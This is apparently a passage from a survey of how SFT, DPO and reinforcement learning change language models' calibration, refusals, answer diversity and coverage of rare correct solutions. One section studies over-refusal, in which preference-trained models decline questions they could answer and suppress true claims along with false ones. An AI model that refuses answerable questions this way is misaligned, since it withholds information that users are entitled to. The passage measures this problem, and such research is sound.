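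None of these calibration studies grouped questions by how well known their subjects were. TriviaQA and SimpleQA both mix famous and obscure subjects, so a rise in ECE on either could come from questions about famous subjects, obscure ones, or both. PopQA lists monthly page views for each subject, so it would be simple to compute ECE separately for popular and obscure subjects on Tülu 3's SFT and DPO checkpoints. If the argument about room for error is right, ECE should increase more from SFT to DPO on the obscure subjects.

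### Scoring a model that can decline

A model that can detect when it is guessing can decline to answer instead of only reporting low confidence. Whether declining improves its score depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a test has 100 questions about obscure subjects, and the model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 30 questions and a 10% chance on each of the other 70. The table compares three policies under three penalties for a wrong answer. A right answer earns one point, and declining earns none.

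| | Right | Wrong | Declined | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 34 | 66 | 0 | 34 | −32 | −164 |
| Declines the 70 likely misses | 27 | 3 | 70 | 27 | 24 | 18 |
| Declines half of each kind | 17 | 33 | 50 | 17 | −16 | −82 |

If wrong answers aren't penalized, declining to answer can only lower the score. The second policy makes 63 fewer false statements but scores 7 points lower. Anyone comparing the two by accuracy alone would conclude that the cautious model knew less, although both have the same knowledge.

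Kalai and colleagues propose basing the penalty for a wrong answer on a confidence threshold t and stating it in the question's instructions. A wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, so an answer with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t) on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 for 90%. The AA-Omniscience index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, uses a penalty of 1, so it rewards guessing only when a model is more likely to be right than wrong.

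A penalty helps only if the model's confidence is roughly accurate. A model that was 95% sure of all 100 answers would answer every question even under the largest of these penalties. A better penalised score alone also doesn't show that the refusals were well placed. Declining half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones improves the score from −164 to −82, but the share of attempted answers that are right stays at 34%. The second policy raises that share to 90%.

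Few benchmarks penalise guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has an AI judge score answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that an honest refusal could score lower than a fair answer containing a false statement. A developer who picks checkpoints by these benchmarks will tend to favour checkpoints that guess, even if the preference data rewarded honest refusals.

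Declining to answer also complicates the idea that a model should always keep its base model's calibration. The full version of Kalai and colleagues' lower bound on errors, introduced earlier, subtracts a term δ (and some small corrections) from the share of facts that appear once in training. δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it treats as likely and the total probability of those statements in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once and a model never states a false birthday, δ must be at least about 0.2. So a model that replaces its guesses with "I don't know" has to be miscalibrated in this sense, which is better for users. But this doesn't justify the GPT-4 result, because the multiple-choice test measured how GPT-4 divided its probability among four answers.

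### Refusing questions the model could have answered

Becker and colleagues compared checkpoints of Olmo 3 Instruct 7B and found that the model declined to write about 191 more people after DPO. The SFT version had made about 9.4 true claims and 21.3 false ones per biography. If the 191 people were typical, DPO suppressed around 1,800 true claims about them and more than twice as many false ones. They were probably more obscure than average, which would make the number of true claims smaller, though not zero. After DPO, the model made more true claims overall but gave readers less information about these people.

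Released models also omit facts they can produce. In Giordano and Razniewski's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 listed some facts only at high reasoning effort. The tests included no earlier checkpoints, so this caution could come from SFT, preference training or the prompt.

Some refusals result from training models to decline harmful requests, not from a lack of knowledge, and a model may extend these refusals to questions about private people. Du and colleagues compared the internal activity of base and post-trained models. The pattern linked to refusing harmful requests differed between the two versions. The pattern separating true statements from false ones stayed very similar, and the researchers could transfer it from the base model to the post-trained one. They tested simple statements, such as which country a city is in, so the result may not extend to obscure subjects. If it does, a preference-trained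 model that gives a confident but unfounded answer about a rare fact still contains some signal that the answer is doubtful, and further training could teach the model to use it.

A tester could measure how many refusals are unnecessary by telling a DPO checkpoint to guess on every question it declines, then grading the guesses. If 5% were right, the refusals would be sensible under any of the penalties above. If 60% were right, the model would be too cautious for a user who wants any answer that is more likely right than wrong, but not for one who needs to be 90% sure.

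## Repeated sampling: how many different answers remain

A user can often spot a guess by asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers disagree (see the section on confidence). Post-training usually makes repeated answers more alike, which weakens this check. But more uniform answers can also mean that the model makes fewer mistakes, or only that its wording varies less.

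### Wording and content

Researchers measure variety in wording by counting the different short word sequences in a set of answers. They often measure variety in content with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a small neural network assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The embedding distance of a set is the average distance between all pairs of answers. It is 0 if the answers are identical and close to 1 if they are unrelated.

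Answers can become more varied in wording while becoming more similar in content. Karouzos and colleagues had Olmo 3's base model and its finished Think model write short stories. From the base model to the Think model, the wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An AI judge still preferred the Think model's stories 97% of the time. Some of the rise in the wording score may have come from the base model repeating itself within stories, which also lowers the score.

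Embedding distance is poorly suited to comparing short facts. "Kalai was born on 3 July" and "Kalai was born on 15 June" differ only in the date, so they would probably get similar embeddings, although they can't both be true. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also used a classifier that predicts whether one answer implies or contradicts another.

Another measure, semantic entropy, groups answers with the same meaning and calculates how evenly the answers are spread across the groups. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen 0.5B, a very small model, answered a multiple-choice question five times with D, A, B, D and C. The shares of the four letters are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The entropy is the sum of −share × log₂(share), which is 1.92 bits here. Raising 2 to that power gives an effective number of 3.8, meaning the answers are as varied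 as 3.8 equally common ones. If all five answers had agreed, the entropy would be 0 and the effective number 1.

The Vendi score estimates the effective number of different answers directly from embeddings, without forming clusters. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers to each prompt, so the highest possible score was 16. The average was about 3.4 for the base model and 1.8 for the finished models.

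### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) made an early controlled comparison of SFT, RLHF and best-of-N, which draws several answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. RLHF models performed better than SFT models on inputs unlike the training data, but their answers were less varied. This gave later researchers reason to suspect RLHF when they found that chatbots repeated themselves.

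Karouzos and colleagues' study of Olmo 3 complicates these findings. They tested 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming and questions about contested values. The table shows how much each training stage changed embedding distance, as a percentage of the base model's. The last row gives the average for six models that had reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, without SFT or DPO.

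| Training line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The Think and Instruct lines went through the same kinds of training and ended with similar variety, but their variety fell at different points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the SFT data. The Think line learned from about 2.3 million answers generated by two models, while the Instruct line's 2.2 million examples came from a wider range of sources.

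The Instruct line's SFT also started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model, so its 38% loss is the net result of a 62% loss and a partial recovery. SFT reduced variety with one dataset and restored some of it with another.

Other experiments also suggest that SFT data matters. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compared training on solutions written by twelve models with training on solutions from one, keeping the number of examples fixed. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-1.7B had higher coverage when its SFT solutions came from all twelve models.

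Prolonged SFT can also make correct answers disappear from a model's samples before any preference training begins. In *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026), extending SFT until the training loss was almost zero raised single-answer accuracy on competition mathematics from 15.2% to 15.8% but lowered coverage from 30.5% to 27.0%.

It is less clear why DPO removed so much more variety from the Instruct line. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think line had little left to lose. That can't fully explain the difference, because DPO also removed a larger share of the Instruct line's remaining variety, about 37% compared with about 10% for the Think line. The Instruct line's preference data also included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT models. Swapping the two preference datasets would show how much of the difference came from the data.

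Neither written-out reasoning nor the sampling temperature explains the overall losses in variety. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped the Think models from writing out their reasoning, the variety generally did not return. They also sampled from every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. The base model's embedding distance was about 11% lower at 0.6 than at 1.0, so using the recommended setting would have made the losses look slightly larger.

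### Fewer errors or fewer correct answers

Suppose a base model answers a mathematics problem sixteen times and gets nine answers right and seven wrong in different ways. If training makes all sixteen right, the answers vary less because the errors are gone, and accuracy improves.

To tell whether training narrows the range of good answers or only removes errors, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with answers that a program can check. They measured embedding distance across all the answers and then across only the correct ones. A fall in both measurements means that training has narrowed the range of good answers, while a fall in only the first comes from removing errors.

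They report that 83.4% of the fall in variety on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, remained when only correct answers were counted. The share was 57–64% in mathematics, 38% on the programming problems in MBPP, and less than 10% on HumanEval, another programming test. However, their detailed figures imply shares above 90% on IFEval and above 60% on MBPP for the finished Think and Instruct models. The 38% figure therefore doesn't show that most of the variety lost on MBPP consisted of errors.

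The comparison is also uneven, because the second measurement includes only problems that a model solves at least twice. The base model solved fewer problems, and presumably easier ones, so its correct answers may have been unusually similar. If so, training narrowed the range of correct answers more than the study reports.

A model's answers can become less varied because it gives wrong answers less often or because it gives fewer different correct ones, and the total loss of variety doesn't show which happened. Giving wrong answers less often makes a single answer more likely to be right. Having fewer different correct answers doesn't affect someone who asks once and needs any working solution, but it can matter to someone who wants an alternative proof or program.

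How much a model's answers vary also determines how much a user gains by asking the same question sixteen times and taking the most common answer. On GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, this raised the base model's accuracy from 56.0% to 80.4%, but the finished Think model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. The Think model's answers were nearly always right already, and when it got a problem wrong, it tended to get it wrong repeatedly.

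On a question with one short true answer, correct replies differ mostly in wording, so losing that variety matters little. Losing the true answer itself is more serious, but Karouzos and colleagues' split can't detect it, because a question drops out of the second measurement when the model no longer gives any correct answers to it.

### When all the samples agree

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten answers to each of the first 200 TruthfulQA questions. All ten fell into a single cluster on 28.5% of questions for the finished Qwen3-14B and on 1.0% for its base model.

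Liu also tested two existing models at successive stages of training. For Zephyr, built from Mistral 7B, the share of questions with a single cluster was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. For Tülu 3 8B, it was 0% for the base and SFT models and 0.5%, or one question, after DPO and RLVR. Preference training therefore does not always make answers severely uniform.

Liu calls these groups semantic clusters, but the main method compares spelling. It puts two answers in the same cluster if they share at least 40% of their distinct pairs of neighbouring characters. "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon" and "The Great Wall is not visible from the Moon" share about 90%, so the method would group them despite their opposite meanings. It would separate the second sentence from "No, astronauts can't see it from there", because they share only about 30%.

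Methods that try to compare meaning give very different results. Qwen3-14B answered each of the same 200 questions ten times. Clustering by embeddings at Liu's chosen threshold put all ten answers in one group on 71.5% of questions, while classifiers that checked whether answers implied each other did so on 6–9%.

The results also depend on answer length. Liu cut answers off after 40 tokens, and when Liu allowed 200 tokens on a subset of 50 questions, the share with a single cluster fell from 32% to 8%. Longer answers give a model more room to vary its wording, so part of that fall may come from differences in wording rather than content. The finished Qwen3-14B is clearly more repetitive than its base model, but 28.5% is not a reliable estimate of how often its answers to a question all mean the same thing.

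Semantic entropy can't detect an error when all the sampled answers agree. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes a model that gives the same wrong answer five times. The entropy is zero, as it would be for five correct answers. If every question in a group has zero entropy, the measure can't separate right answers from wrong ones, and its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

Liu found that token entropy, which can be computed from a single answer, worked slightly better on these questions. It measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, averaged over the answer. When Qwen3-14B's ten answers formed one cluster, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603. Over all 790 questions in Liu's version of TruthfulQA, token entropy scored 0.599 and semantic entropy scored 0.548, so neither distinguished correct from incorrect answers well. The small language model that judged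 the answers agreed with TruthfulQA's reference answers only 77% of the time, which may have lowered both scores.

TruthfulQA is a particularly hard test for checks based on repeated sampling, because models often repeat popular myths consistently. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 on TruthfulQA. Wrong answers had higher entropy than right ones on average, but the two groups overlapped too much for the difference to be useful. A classifier that read the models' internal activations scored between 0.77 and 0.92, so the activations contained information about correctness that the repeated answers did not show.

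In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure on questions that depend more on recall. They tested five pairs of base and instruct models on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for the base models and 0.51 for the instruct models.

When the instruct models had given an error an average token probability of at least 0.95, repeated sampling produced the same false name in 68.4% of cases. This is unsurprising, since the researchers had selected answers with little room to vary. If the AUROC figures also come mainly from such cases, they overstate the problem for ordinary questions.

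Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase in confident errors to changes in the weights, but judging by their figures, the prompt format seems to have mattered at least as much. Removing the chat template eliminated about half of the increase in Mistral 7B, two-thirds in Qwen3 8B and 85% in Llama 3 8B. A user may therefore get a more informative set of answers from the same weights by changing the prompt format.

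Repeated sampling doesn't always fail, either. In Liu's test of Mistral-7B-Instruct with longer answers, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.64. In the multiple-choice example, Qwen 0.5B's token entropy indicated almost complete certainty in D, yet its five samples included four different letters. The two measurements probably used different settings, because a model that gave D a probability above 0.999 would almost never produce another letter at an ordinary temperature. Still, the example is a reason to check both signals on the model being tested.

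### SFT or DPO

Liu concludes that DPO, not SFT, is mainly responsible for the collapse, which seems to contradict Karouzos and colleagues' results for the Think line. But Liu's evidence is weak. In the Zephyr line, the increase from 1.5% to 4.0% is from three questions to eight, which could easily be chance.

The average number of clusters, which uses every question, gives a different result. In the Zephyr line it fell from 9.28 to 8.63 after SFT and to 8.01 after DPO, so the two stages reduced variety by about the same amount. In the Tülu 3 line it fell from 9.46 to 9.02 after SFT, then rose to 9.31 after DPO and RLVR. These later stages restored most of the variety that SFT had removed, although Liu counts Tülu 3 as further evidence against DPO.

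No SFT checkpoint of Qwen3-14B is publicly available, so Liu could not determine which training stage caused the largest effect in the study. The stage that appears responsible can also depend on how variety is measured. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that SFT and reward-based training affect the variety of next-token predictions differently from the variety of whole answers.

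Karouzos and colleagues also tested TruthfulQA, which allows a closer comparison with Liu. The table shows embedding distance, the share of questions answered correctly in one try, and coverage with sixteen tries.

| | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct: embedding distance | 0.353 | 0.327 | 0.158 | 0.115 |
| Think: embedding distance | 0.353 | 0.119 | 0.074 | 0.075 |
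| Instruct: correct in one try | 10.0% | 9.4% | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| Think: correct in one try | 10.0% | 9.7% | 7.0% | 8.6% |
| Instruct: coverage | 28.5% | 24.0% | 20.8% | 19.6% |
| Think: coverage | 28.5% | 21.5% | 13.8% | 19.3% |

On this test, DPO caused most of the loss of variety in the Instruct line and SFT caused most of it in the Think line. The stage responsible therefore depends on the training recipe, even when the questions and the measure are the same, so differences in tasks and metrics don't fully explain why the two papers disagree.

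### What less variety means for facts

A model that has learned the answer to a question should give it every time. When Liu asked a model what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, all ten answers correctly said that the seeds pass through the body harmlessly. But when Liu asked what Paul Revere said on his midnight ride, the model sometimes gave the popular misquotation, "The British are coming!", and sometimes the historical version, "The Regulars are coming out".

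Measures of variety don't show whether sharpening has favoured a true answer or a false one. Suppose a model is right eight times out of ten about a famous film and twice out of ten about an obscure one, and gives a single wrong answer for each film the rest of the time. The effective number of answers is about 1.6 for both films. If training makes the model always give its more common answer, that number falls to 1 for both, although the model has lost the true answer only for the obscure film.

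In the Olmo 3 results on TruthfulQA, changes in embedding distance, a measure of variety, were a poor guide to changes in the coverage of true answers. In the Instruct line, SFT hardly changed embedding distance, but coverage fell by 4.5 points. DPO then halved embedding distance, but coverage fell by only 3.2 points. In the Think line, reinforcement learning left embedding distance almost unchanged and raised coverage by 5.5 points.

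Still, coverage fell by about nine points in both lines between the base and finished models, while single-try accuracy fell by less than two. This is consistent with the theory of sharpening, which predicts that models lose true answers that were already uncommon. But even the base model got only 10% of answers right, which suggests that the grader accepted few answers that weren't worded like a reference answer. A model that phrases the truth in several ways is more likely to match such a grader's reference, so some of the drop in coverage may reflect less varied wording rather than fewer true answers.

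Taking the most common of sixteen answers also lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA for the base and finished models, probably because the most common answer was often a common myth. The base model's accuracy fell from 10.0% to 8.6%, and the finished Think model's from 8.6% to 6.9%. When the most common answer is wrong, more variety helps only if the user can check the less common ones.

Agreement between samples is a particularly weak sign of truth for little-known subjects. Huang and colleagues sorted the PopQA questions by monthly Wikipedia page views and found that confident errors were most common for subjects with 10 to 10,000 views. These subjects may be well enough known for a model to make a plausible guess, but not a reliable one. If a finished model names the same director ten times for a film in this range, a user still needs to check the answer.

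## Reinforcement learning and rare correct solutions

If preference training makes a model's answers more alike, the cause could be raters' taste for familiar text or the optimisation itself. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) helps to separate these causes because a program checks each answer, so common and unusual solutions earn the same reward if both are correct. If the unusual solutions still become rarer during training, raters' taste can't be the cause.

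### How GRPO can lose a correct answer

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model samples a group of answers to each problem, often 8 to 32, and the program gives each one a score, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes the answers that scored above average more likely and the others less likely. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

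Suppose a model solves a problem by a standard method with probability 0.50 and by an unusual but correct method with probability 0.01, and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. A group of 16 sampled answers will not include the unusual method about 85% of the time (0.99¹⁶). A typical group contains eight standard solutions and eight wrong answers. In a simplified model where each option has its own adjustable weight, one large training step might multiply the standard method's weight by 1.5, divide the wrong answer's by 1.5 and leave the unusual method's unchanged. The total weight rises, but the probabilities must add up to one, so the unusual method's probability falls. The table shows the effect of repeating this step.

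| | Standard method | Unusual method | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.500 | 0.0100 | 0.490 |
| After one step | 0.690 | 0.0092 | 0.301 |
| After three steps | 0.916 | 0.0054 | 0.079 |
| After five steps | 0.981 | 0.0026 | 0.017 |

The chance that the unusual method appears in the next group has fallen from 15% to 4%. If it appears once alongside eight standard solutions, the standard method gets eight times as much reinforcement. The unusual method can still gain probability when most of the group is wrong, because lowering the probability of wrong answers frees probability for everything else.

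In the optimum described in the theory section, two answers with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) studies GRPO without the KL penalty, where nothing keeps that ratio fixed. A model that always uses one correct method and a model that uses every correct method equally often both earn the maximum reward, so which one training produces depends on chance and the starting probabilities. The paper shows that the gap between a common and a rare correct solution tends to widen, and widens faster as it grows. Once a solution's probability is far below one divided by the group size, the solution is hardly ever sampled and its probability is unlikely to recover.

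A factual question with one right answer is different because no other correct answer competes for the reward. If the right answer is among the sampled responses, it gets all the reinforcement, which may be why reinforcement learning recovered little-known facts in the PopQA experiments. If it isn't, only training on other questions can change the model's answer.

### Likely and unlikely proofs

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, looked for this bias in proofs written for Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. They used GRPO to train a proof-writing model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, on about 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. On 200 other theorems, the trained model did much better than the original when both had up to 16 attempts at each, but worse when both had several hundred.

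He et al. then took the correct proofs sampled for the first 800 problems and ranked those in each group by their probability before training. GRPO tended to raise the probability of the likelier proofs, but almost never that of the rarest. A failure to sample the rare proofs can't explain this, because all of them had been sampled. The researchers suspect a bias in the optimiser. Another possibility is that common proofs resemble one another, so rewarding one also makes the others more probable.

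The proposed remedy, the unlikeliness reward, gives about 0.75 to the most probable correct proof in a group and close to 1 to the least probable, while wrong proofs still get zero. The best version also takes two optimisation steps on each batch instead of one and raises the KL penalty. Within 32 attempts, the original model solved 7,707 of the 9,600 training theorems, ordinary GRPO solved 7,860, and the new version solved 8,065. The unlikeliness reward slightly lowered success with one or two attempts. Raising the KL penalty alone prevented the loss at large numbers of attempts but brought little improvement over the original model.

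A proof can be improbable without being unconventional. He et al. ranked proofs by the probability of the whole text, so a long proof using a standard argument could rank as less probable than a short proof using an unusual method.

### Correct answers that never enter the group

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often GRPO learns from a problem without seeing a particular rare solution. If the model has a probability μ of answering correctly by any method and τ of using the rare one, then for a group of N answers this probability is:

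> (1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

The first term is the chance that the rare solution is missing. The other two exclude groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, because the model learns nothing from them. The table applies the formula to the example above, where μ is 0.51 and τ is 0.01, and gives the researchers' results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over six mathematics tests.

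| Group size | Learns without the rare solution (example) | Qwen2.5-7B: correct in one try | Qwen2.5-7B: coverage with 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 84% | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 92% | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 85% | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| 32 | 72% | 39.2% | 70.1% |

Very small groups often teach the model nothing, and large groups are more likely to include the rare solution, so the risk is greatest at intermediate sizes. Coverage was also lowest at a group size of 8. Training with groups of 2 or 4 slightly increased coverage from the base model's 70.5%, while groups of 8 reduced it by more than six points. The exact match at 8 is partly luck, since real problems have many different values of μ and τ.

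Plyusov and colleagues also proved that the total probability of correct answers can rise while the probability of the unsampled ones falls. Their remedy, F-GRPO, gives less weight to problems the model already solves often. With the usual setting, a group of eight answers gets 35% of its normal weight if seven are correct and 94% if one is correct. At this group size, F-GRPO raised coverage in mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3%, which only restored the base model's coverage, and raised single-try accuracy from 37.3% to 38.6%. On three tests outside mathematics, it raised coverage from 55.9% to 63.3%, still well below the base model's 70.7%.

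One of their experiments is closer to a factual question, because it used mazes for which only one route counted as correct. Coverage could still fall during GRPO training, though F-GRPO reduced the drop. A model can therefore lose a correct answer even when there is no other correct answer, presumably because training on some mazes changes its behaviour on others.

Lochab and colleagues propose UCPO, a method that gives more reinforcement to the improbable correct answers in a group and less to the probable ones, without changing the total. In three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, average coverage with 64 tries was 3.5 to 4.8 points higher than with GRPO. Single-try accuracy fell by two points in the smallest model and hardly changed in the others. The largest gain on any one test was about 13 points on AIME 2024, which amounts to only four of its 30 problems. UCPO also beat the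 researchers' version of F-GRPO by one or two points on average coverage. The main results compare training methods with one another, so they don't show whether UCPO preserved all the coverage of the starting models.

Coverage doesn't measure how many different correct solutions a model can find. The share of equations that were unique among a model's correct solutions rose from 0.182 with GRPO to 0.215 with UCPO, but different equations can use the same method. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces problems that allow a more direct count, because a program can check whether a model's solution is correct and identify which solution it is. In one type of problem, the model must colour the points of a network so that linked points have different colours.

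Qwen2.5-3B was trained with three RLVR methods on five kinds of problem. In 14 of the 15 combinations of method and problem type, two correct answers to the same problem were less likely to differ after training. Of 128 programming problems, the model solved 73 in more than one way before training and as few as 22 afterward.

Frontier models were highly repetitive too. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 colouring problems eight times each and got all 1,024 answers right, but 95% of pairs of answers to the same problem gave the same colouring. Even 512 attempts per problem missed many known solutions. This test included no earlier checkpoint, so it doesn't show that RLVR caused the repetition.

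d'Aliberti and colleagues' remedy is to save one example of each distinct solution found during training and keep training on all of them equally. This raised both accuracy and variety at three model sizes. It can preserve a rare solution after a single lucky sample, but it can't help with one that the model never samples.

### Do base models solve more problems?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) largely started the dispute about RLVR and coverage with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after RLVR. The trained models did better with one try, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. In the mathematics experiments, reinforcement learning started directly from base models, so SFT can't have caused the loss of coverage.

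The researchers also tracked one model, Qwen2.5-7B, during training. The table shows its results on 821 competition problems that were not in the training set.

| Training steps | Correct in one try | Coverage with 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Single-try accuracy rose mostly in the first 150 steps, while coverage fell mostly after that. Stopping this run early would have kept most of the accuracy gain with little loss of coverage.

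In a separate comparison on AIME 2024, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. An RLVR version solved 19, all of which the base version had also solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't teach it new ones. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning increased coverage.

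Critics objected that a model given hundreds of tries may reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. In the conference version, Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) argue that RLVR promotes correct reasoning and reduces lucky guesses.

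Lucky guesses probably don't explain the whole result, though the objection is reasonable. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to school mathematics problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its tries. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

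Guessing would be a much bigger problem in a similar study of facts. A model that picked dates at random would have about a 50% chance of naming Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday at least once in 256 tries. Coverage with that many samples is therefore weak evidence of whether a model knows a short fact.

A second reply is that the RLVR runs were too short. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that training first concentrates on solutions the model is already likely to produce, which can reduce coverage, and that prolonged training can then expand it. Nvidia reported that its ProRL method, which trains for many more steps, could widen the range of problems a model solves. The later *BroRL* (2025) samples many more answers per problem, because in theory the harm from unsampled answers shrinks as the number of samples grows. Yue and colleagues had tried sampling 32 answers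 per problem instead of 8, which improved coverage slightly but not enough to match the base model.

In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested the claim about longer training on Nvidia's own ProRL models. They recorded which questions each model solved at least once in many tries, usually more than a thousand. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model had not, but failed on 175 of the 2,563 that the starting model had solved. Losses outnumbered gains by more than three to one, which chance alone would not explain, though it would produce some of both among the hardest questions.

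Longer training did bring gains on a few tasks. In some logic and graph puzzles, the first ProRL model kept its lead even at the largest number of tries. But losses outnumbered gains in all eight trained models that Wu and colleagues compared with their starting points. The losses were small in the larger models. One with 14 billion parameters gained correct solutions to 16 questions, lost them for 23 and kept them for 2,474. The questions included SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, but the totals combine its results with those from logic, science and programming.

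Wu and colleagues also trained copies of one base model on the same mathematics dataset with SFT and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. SFT maintained or increased coverage on all six tests, while DAPO reduced it on four. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, DAPO scored higher with one try (40.8% against 36.0%), but SFT scored higher with 256 (66.9% against 55.2%). Since SFT removed most of the variety from the Olmo 3 Think models, a stage that makes answers more alike does not always make a model solve fewer problems, and whether it does depends partly on what the SFT examples teach.

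Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, increased coverage by helping models with problems they can't learn from through GRPO. In each of three rounds, they located problems that the model solved rarely or not at all in 256 tries. They trained it briefly on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of these, then continued with GRPO. Across five models, average coverage with 256 tries rose 9.8 points above that of the starting models. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by only 0.5 points, so the large losses that Yue and colleagues found are not inevitable. But the gain depended on solutions from outside the model, which supports Yue and colleagues' view that RLVR alone has trouble finding new solutions.

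The same sampling problem could affect RLHF, because it also trains a model on its own answers. DPO usually trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, so it doesn't have the feedback loop in which a rare answer is sampled less and less often. The effect in RLHF could be much larger or smaller, because a reward model seldom gives two answers exactly the same score. It can therefore still rank answers when all of them are wrong, and its scores may favor or penalize an unusual correct one.

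### Unexpected discoveries in 2026

Heavily post-trained systems can still find answers that contradict what experts assume. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, needs exponential time in the worst case. Many results in computer science relied on this hypothesis. In "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026), Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found, without human input, the core of an algorithm fast enough to refute it. Lance Fortnow's "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI also refuted it that month, with a proof checked by Lean. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Lean also checked this disproof, which Gil Kalai discussed in "The Polynomial Hirsch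 Conjecture Is False..." (November 2026).

These results show that a model can still give unconventional answers after post-training, but not how often post-training makes it lose them. A system that can check its work needs to find a proof only once. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 attempts will produce at least one correct proof about 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning could have made that chance ten times higher or ten times lower than it was in the base model, and the published proof would look the same. Measuring the change would require giving earlier checkpoints the same problems, tools and number of attempts.

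Success in mathematics is also weak evidence about the recall of rare facts. A model can combine familiar steps into a new proof, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning. If training has made the true date too improbable to appear in the model's answers, more reasoning may not help the model recall it.

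## Trials of remedies

Researchers have tried to limit the side effects of post-training by changing the training data, the objective, the model's weights, or the way people question the finished model. Earlier sections covered changes to GRPO that protect rare solutions and SFT limited to facts the base model knows. Tests of the other remedies mostly measured variety or general accuracy, and few measured accuracy on rare facts.

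### Choosing better training examples

One remedy is to make the more accurate answer in each pair the preferred one. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had a model write several answers to each prompt, then ranked them either by checking their claims against Wikipedia or by the model's own confidence. DPO on the resulting pairs reduced errors in biographies and medical answers. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) added SFT on answers the model had written itself, so that SFT would not teach it to state unfamiliar facts. Both studies mainly evaluated long answers rather than recall of little-known subjects.

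Training on accurate preferred answers can still do harm. A common method pairs a reference answer, marked as preferred, with the model's own reply, marked as rejected. If the model already knows the fact, the two differ only in length and wording, and DPO makes a correct reply less likely. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara found that about two-thirds of the model's replies in such pairs agreed with the reference answer on the facts.

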